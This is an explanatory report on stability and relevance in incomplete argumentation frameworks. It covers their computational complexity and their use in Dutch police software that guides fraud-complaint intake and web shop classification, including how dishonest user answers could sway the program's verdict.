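An incomplete argument graph divides its arguments and attacks into certain and uncertain ones. A completion is an ordinary argument graph produced by deciding whether each uncertain item is present. In *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (2023), Odekerken, Borg and Bex call an argument stable if it has the same status in every completion. An uncertain item is relevant to an argument that isn't yet stable if settling that item could help make the argument stable.

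Suppose nobody knows whether the shop's confirmation (c) refers to this customer's receipt or to another one from the same day. Its attack on the forgery claim (b) is then uncertain, so there are two completions, one with the attack and one without. The customer gets the refund (t) only in the first, so the verdict is unstable and the uncertain attack is relevant.

If a second employee is known to have confirmed this receipt, the forgery claim fails in both completions, so the refund is stable and nobody needs to ask about the first confirmation.

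That question becomes relevant again if the second employee may have been away that day. The two unknowns give four completions, and the refund fails only if the second employee was away and the first confirmation concerns another receipt. A favourable answer to either question is enough to decide the outcome, but after an unfavourable one the program has to ask the other question.

An incomplete graph can have completions that could never occur. Yuste-Ginel (2026), in *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the example of two arguments with opposite conclusions, where it is unclear which is stronger. At least one must defeat the other, but if the graph lists the two attacks as separate uncertain items, it also has a completion with neither attack. Such extra completions can make a stable verdict look unstable, which leads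 to some unnecessary questions. Leaving out a completion that could occur is more dangerous, because an unstable verdict can then look stable.

### What the program asks

The Dutch police received about 40,000 complaints of online trade fraud a year, according to a 2020 presentation by Odekerken, Borg and Bex, *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*. Typical cases are fake web shops and dishonest sellers on second-hand sites. Under Dutch law, fraud means misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies, so a parcel that never arrives isn't enough on its own. The police's web form left out so much that analysts often had to contact complainants again, according to Odekerken's doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information* (2024).

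The newer program works in five steps:

1. The citizen describes what happened in their own words.
2. The program searches the text for patterns that indicate facts, such as "the buyer paid". The citizen can correct any mistakes on the next screen.
3. The program applies its rules to these facts and builds arguments for and against the claim that the citizen is a victim of fraud.
4. It checks whether further answers could change the status of that claim. If they could, it asks another question and returns to step 3.
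5. Once the claim is stable, it stops, gives its advice and explains the reasons.

For example, someone may write that a product still hasn't arrived after three months. The program asks whether they paid. If they didn't, they can't be a victim of fraud, so it stops. If they did, it asks about the web shop.

The program checks whether claims are stable, not whether single arguments are. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a web shop that presents itself as old, has a page on a review site and has few positive reviews. If the shop registered its address recently, it is suspicious because it is lying about its age. If it didn't, it is suspicious because an established shop should have more reviews. The claim that the shop is suspicious is therefore stable, even though no single argument for it is. A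 program that checked only the argument graph would miss this and ask an unnecessary question.

### Why the program approximates

The table shows how hard the exact questions are. The last row covers rules and facts like those in the police program, and the other rows cover incomplete argument graphs.

| Standard for accepting the target | Finding its current status | Stability | Relevance of one item |
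|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stable, sceptical | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | second level |
| Preferred, credulous | NP-complete | second level | second level |
| Preferred, sceptical | second level | second level | third level |
| Grounded, with rules and facts | P | coNP-complete | second level |

Odekerken has since published a correction to the 2023 paper. Its alternative definition of relevance isn't always equivalent to the original, and the complexity results for graphs hold for the alternative.

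Relevance is harder in the last row because a program has to find a set of answers that makes the claim stable but would not if the answer in question were removed. The program has to solve the stability problem again to check each candidate set.

The police rule set has 43 rules and 60 statements, 30 of which the program can ask about. Those 30 statements have about a billion subsets, although many of these contradict themselves. Trying them all would take too long while a citizen waits for the next question.

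*Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a faster method that sometimes fails to detect stability. A statement has one of four statuses: there is no argument for it, it is accepted, it is rejected, or it is blocked by a conflict that the grounded semantics does not resolve. The method works from the facts through the rules, eliminating statuses that no further answers could produce. If only one status remains for the fraud claim, the claim is stable.

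The check takes polynomial time and never labels an unstable claim stable. If it misses a stable claim, the citizen has to answer a question that can't change the verdict, which is annoying but much better than stopping too early.

Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues compared this approximate method with a new exact one on the police rules, using 351 sets of facts. The approximate method mislabelled 69 of 1,689 claims, or about 4 per cent. The researchers picked the facts at random, so the error rate on real complaints could differ.

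Both methods took about 0.1 seconds on the police rules. On the largest artificial rule sets, with 5,000 statements, the exact method averaged 1 second and the approximate method averaged 82 seconds. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to use the approximate method with rules like these, although the thesis describes the police program as using it.

Choosing a question takes longer. With the police rules, deciding whether one question was relevant took 0.2 seconds on average and at most 4.8 seconds. The search was slowest when few facts were known, as at the start of a conversation. On artificial rule sets with 150 statements, the program solved only 13 of 75 cases within its limits of ten minutes and 32 GB of memory.

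### How much the police use it

Odekerken reports that people had used the intake program over 300,000 times since its launch. Over five years, that would average about 160 times a day, slightly below the "hundreds of users every day" in the 2023 paper. In August 2025, Odekerken and colleagues still described the program as in use. These publications don't show how much the police used it in 2026.

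The usage figures come from the program's developers and don't measure how often its advice was right. They do show that stability checking works at scale in a public service, which hasn't been shown for most of the methods in this report.

The police also have a program that helps analysts classify suspicious web shops by comparing each shop with earlier cases. Suppose analysts classified a shop as fraudulent because it had no terms and conditions and had drawn some complaints, even though it offered a safe way to pay. Another shop with no terms and conditions, more complaints and no safe way to pay must then be classified as fraudulent too. If some of a shop's features are unknown, the program checks whether they could change the result and shows the analyst which ones to investigate.

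### Choosing arguments that win in every completion

The definition of stability assumes that nobody responds to what the uncertain part turns out to contain. The control frameworks of Dimopoulos and colleagues add a party that can prepare for the uncertainty by choosing which of its own arguments to use. *Possible Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) calls this party's control "necessary" if a single choice gets the target accepted in every completion.

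In the refund file with the uncertain confirmation, the customer may also have a bank statement that refutes the forgery claim. If the customer presents it, the refund succeeds whether or not the confirmation refers to the right receipt. The customer therefore has control and doesn't need to find out what the employee meant.

More arguments don't always help. One of Mailly's examples can be recast as a dispute in which a manager's waiver defeats two objections to the refund. Two threats remain:

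- A note may turn up that conflicts with the waiver.
- A remark already in the file may count against the refund.

The customer has one reply to the remark and two to the note. However, the first reply to the note also defeats the reply to the remark, and the reply to the remark defeats the second reply to the note. No selection of replies answers both the remark and the note, and presenting all three leaves the remark unanswered.

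The customer can still win in some completions, which Mailly calls "possible" control. He compares this to the position of a defence lawyer, who only has to show that the client may be innocent. Deciding whether a party has possible control is NP-complete under the grounded semantics.

A shop that wants to keep the money could likewise look for a set of objections that defeats the refund claim no matter what evidence the customer has yet to present.

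### Stability compared with the distance to change

The distance to change counts the edits needed to alter a verdict, whereas stability allows any number of changes from a fixed list. If the permitted edits are exactly the ways of settling the listed uncertainties, a verdict is stable exactly when its distance is infinite. Otherwise, the two measures can disagree, as these refund files show:

| Refund file | Is the refund stable? | Fewest deleted attacks that lose it |
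|---|---|---|
| One certain confirmation, which defeats the forgery claim and 20 similar claims that may still arrive | yes | 1 |
| Five confirmations, each of which may concern another receipt | no | 5 |

The first refund survives all 20 new accusations but fails if an adversary deletes one attack that the list treats as certain. The second survives any four deletions, but all five confirmations could be about something else. Stability is the better measure when the main problem is missing information, and the distance is better when someone may tamper with what is already in the file.

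### False answers and unforeseen arguments

The police program treats the citizen's answers as facts that no argument can attack. Once someone says they paid, it excludes every case in which they didn't. If the answer was a lie, the program can still be correct that the fraud claim is stable given the answers. An honest answer, however, would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

Under the simplified rules in the 2020 presentation, a buyer counts as a victim of fraud if they sent money, received nothing and dealt with a shop that has a suspicious web address and isn't on a list of trusted shops. A buyer who never paid but meets the other conditions can satisfy these rules by falsely answering one question, whether they sent money.

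The stopping rule makes this problem worse. The program stops as soon as it detects that the verdict is stable, so unless the approximate method delayed detection, a different verdict was still possible before the last answer. The verdict therefore depends on that answer, and the program doesn't ask for a second piece of evidence to confirm it. Because the program asks only relevant questions, its questions also show a liar which facts can still affect the verdict.

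A designer could reduce this risk by withdrawing each answer in turn and checking whether the verdict is still stable. At 0.1 seconds per check, ten answers would take about a second. The program could then ask for proof of the answers that the verdict depends on, such as a bank record of the payment.

This wouldn't help with arguments that nobody foresaw. In one of Odekerken's examples, a man pays for a bicycle and suspects fraud when it hasn't arrived after three days. A police officer points out that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle may still come. If the people who wrote the rules hadn't thought of strikes, a program would never ask about one, and it could label the fraud claim stable without checking for the best objection to it.

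The web shop program deals with adversaries more directly, because the people behind fraudulent shops adapt to takedown procedures. Software can detect that a shop displays a safe payment option, but the option may not work, so the program keeps both possibilities open until an analyst has tested the payment. This is a sensible way to handle evidence that an adversary controls, and the intake program could treat some of its users' answers the same way.

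Mistakes in one program can also affect the other. Shops that analysts classify as honest can go on the intake program's list of trustworthy shops. A fraudster who got their shop onto this list could weaken every later complaint about it, even truthful ones.

None of the accounts of the police software described above reports a test with dishonest users, though someone may have run one elsewhere.
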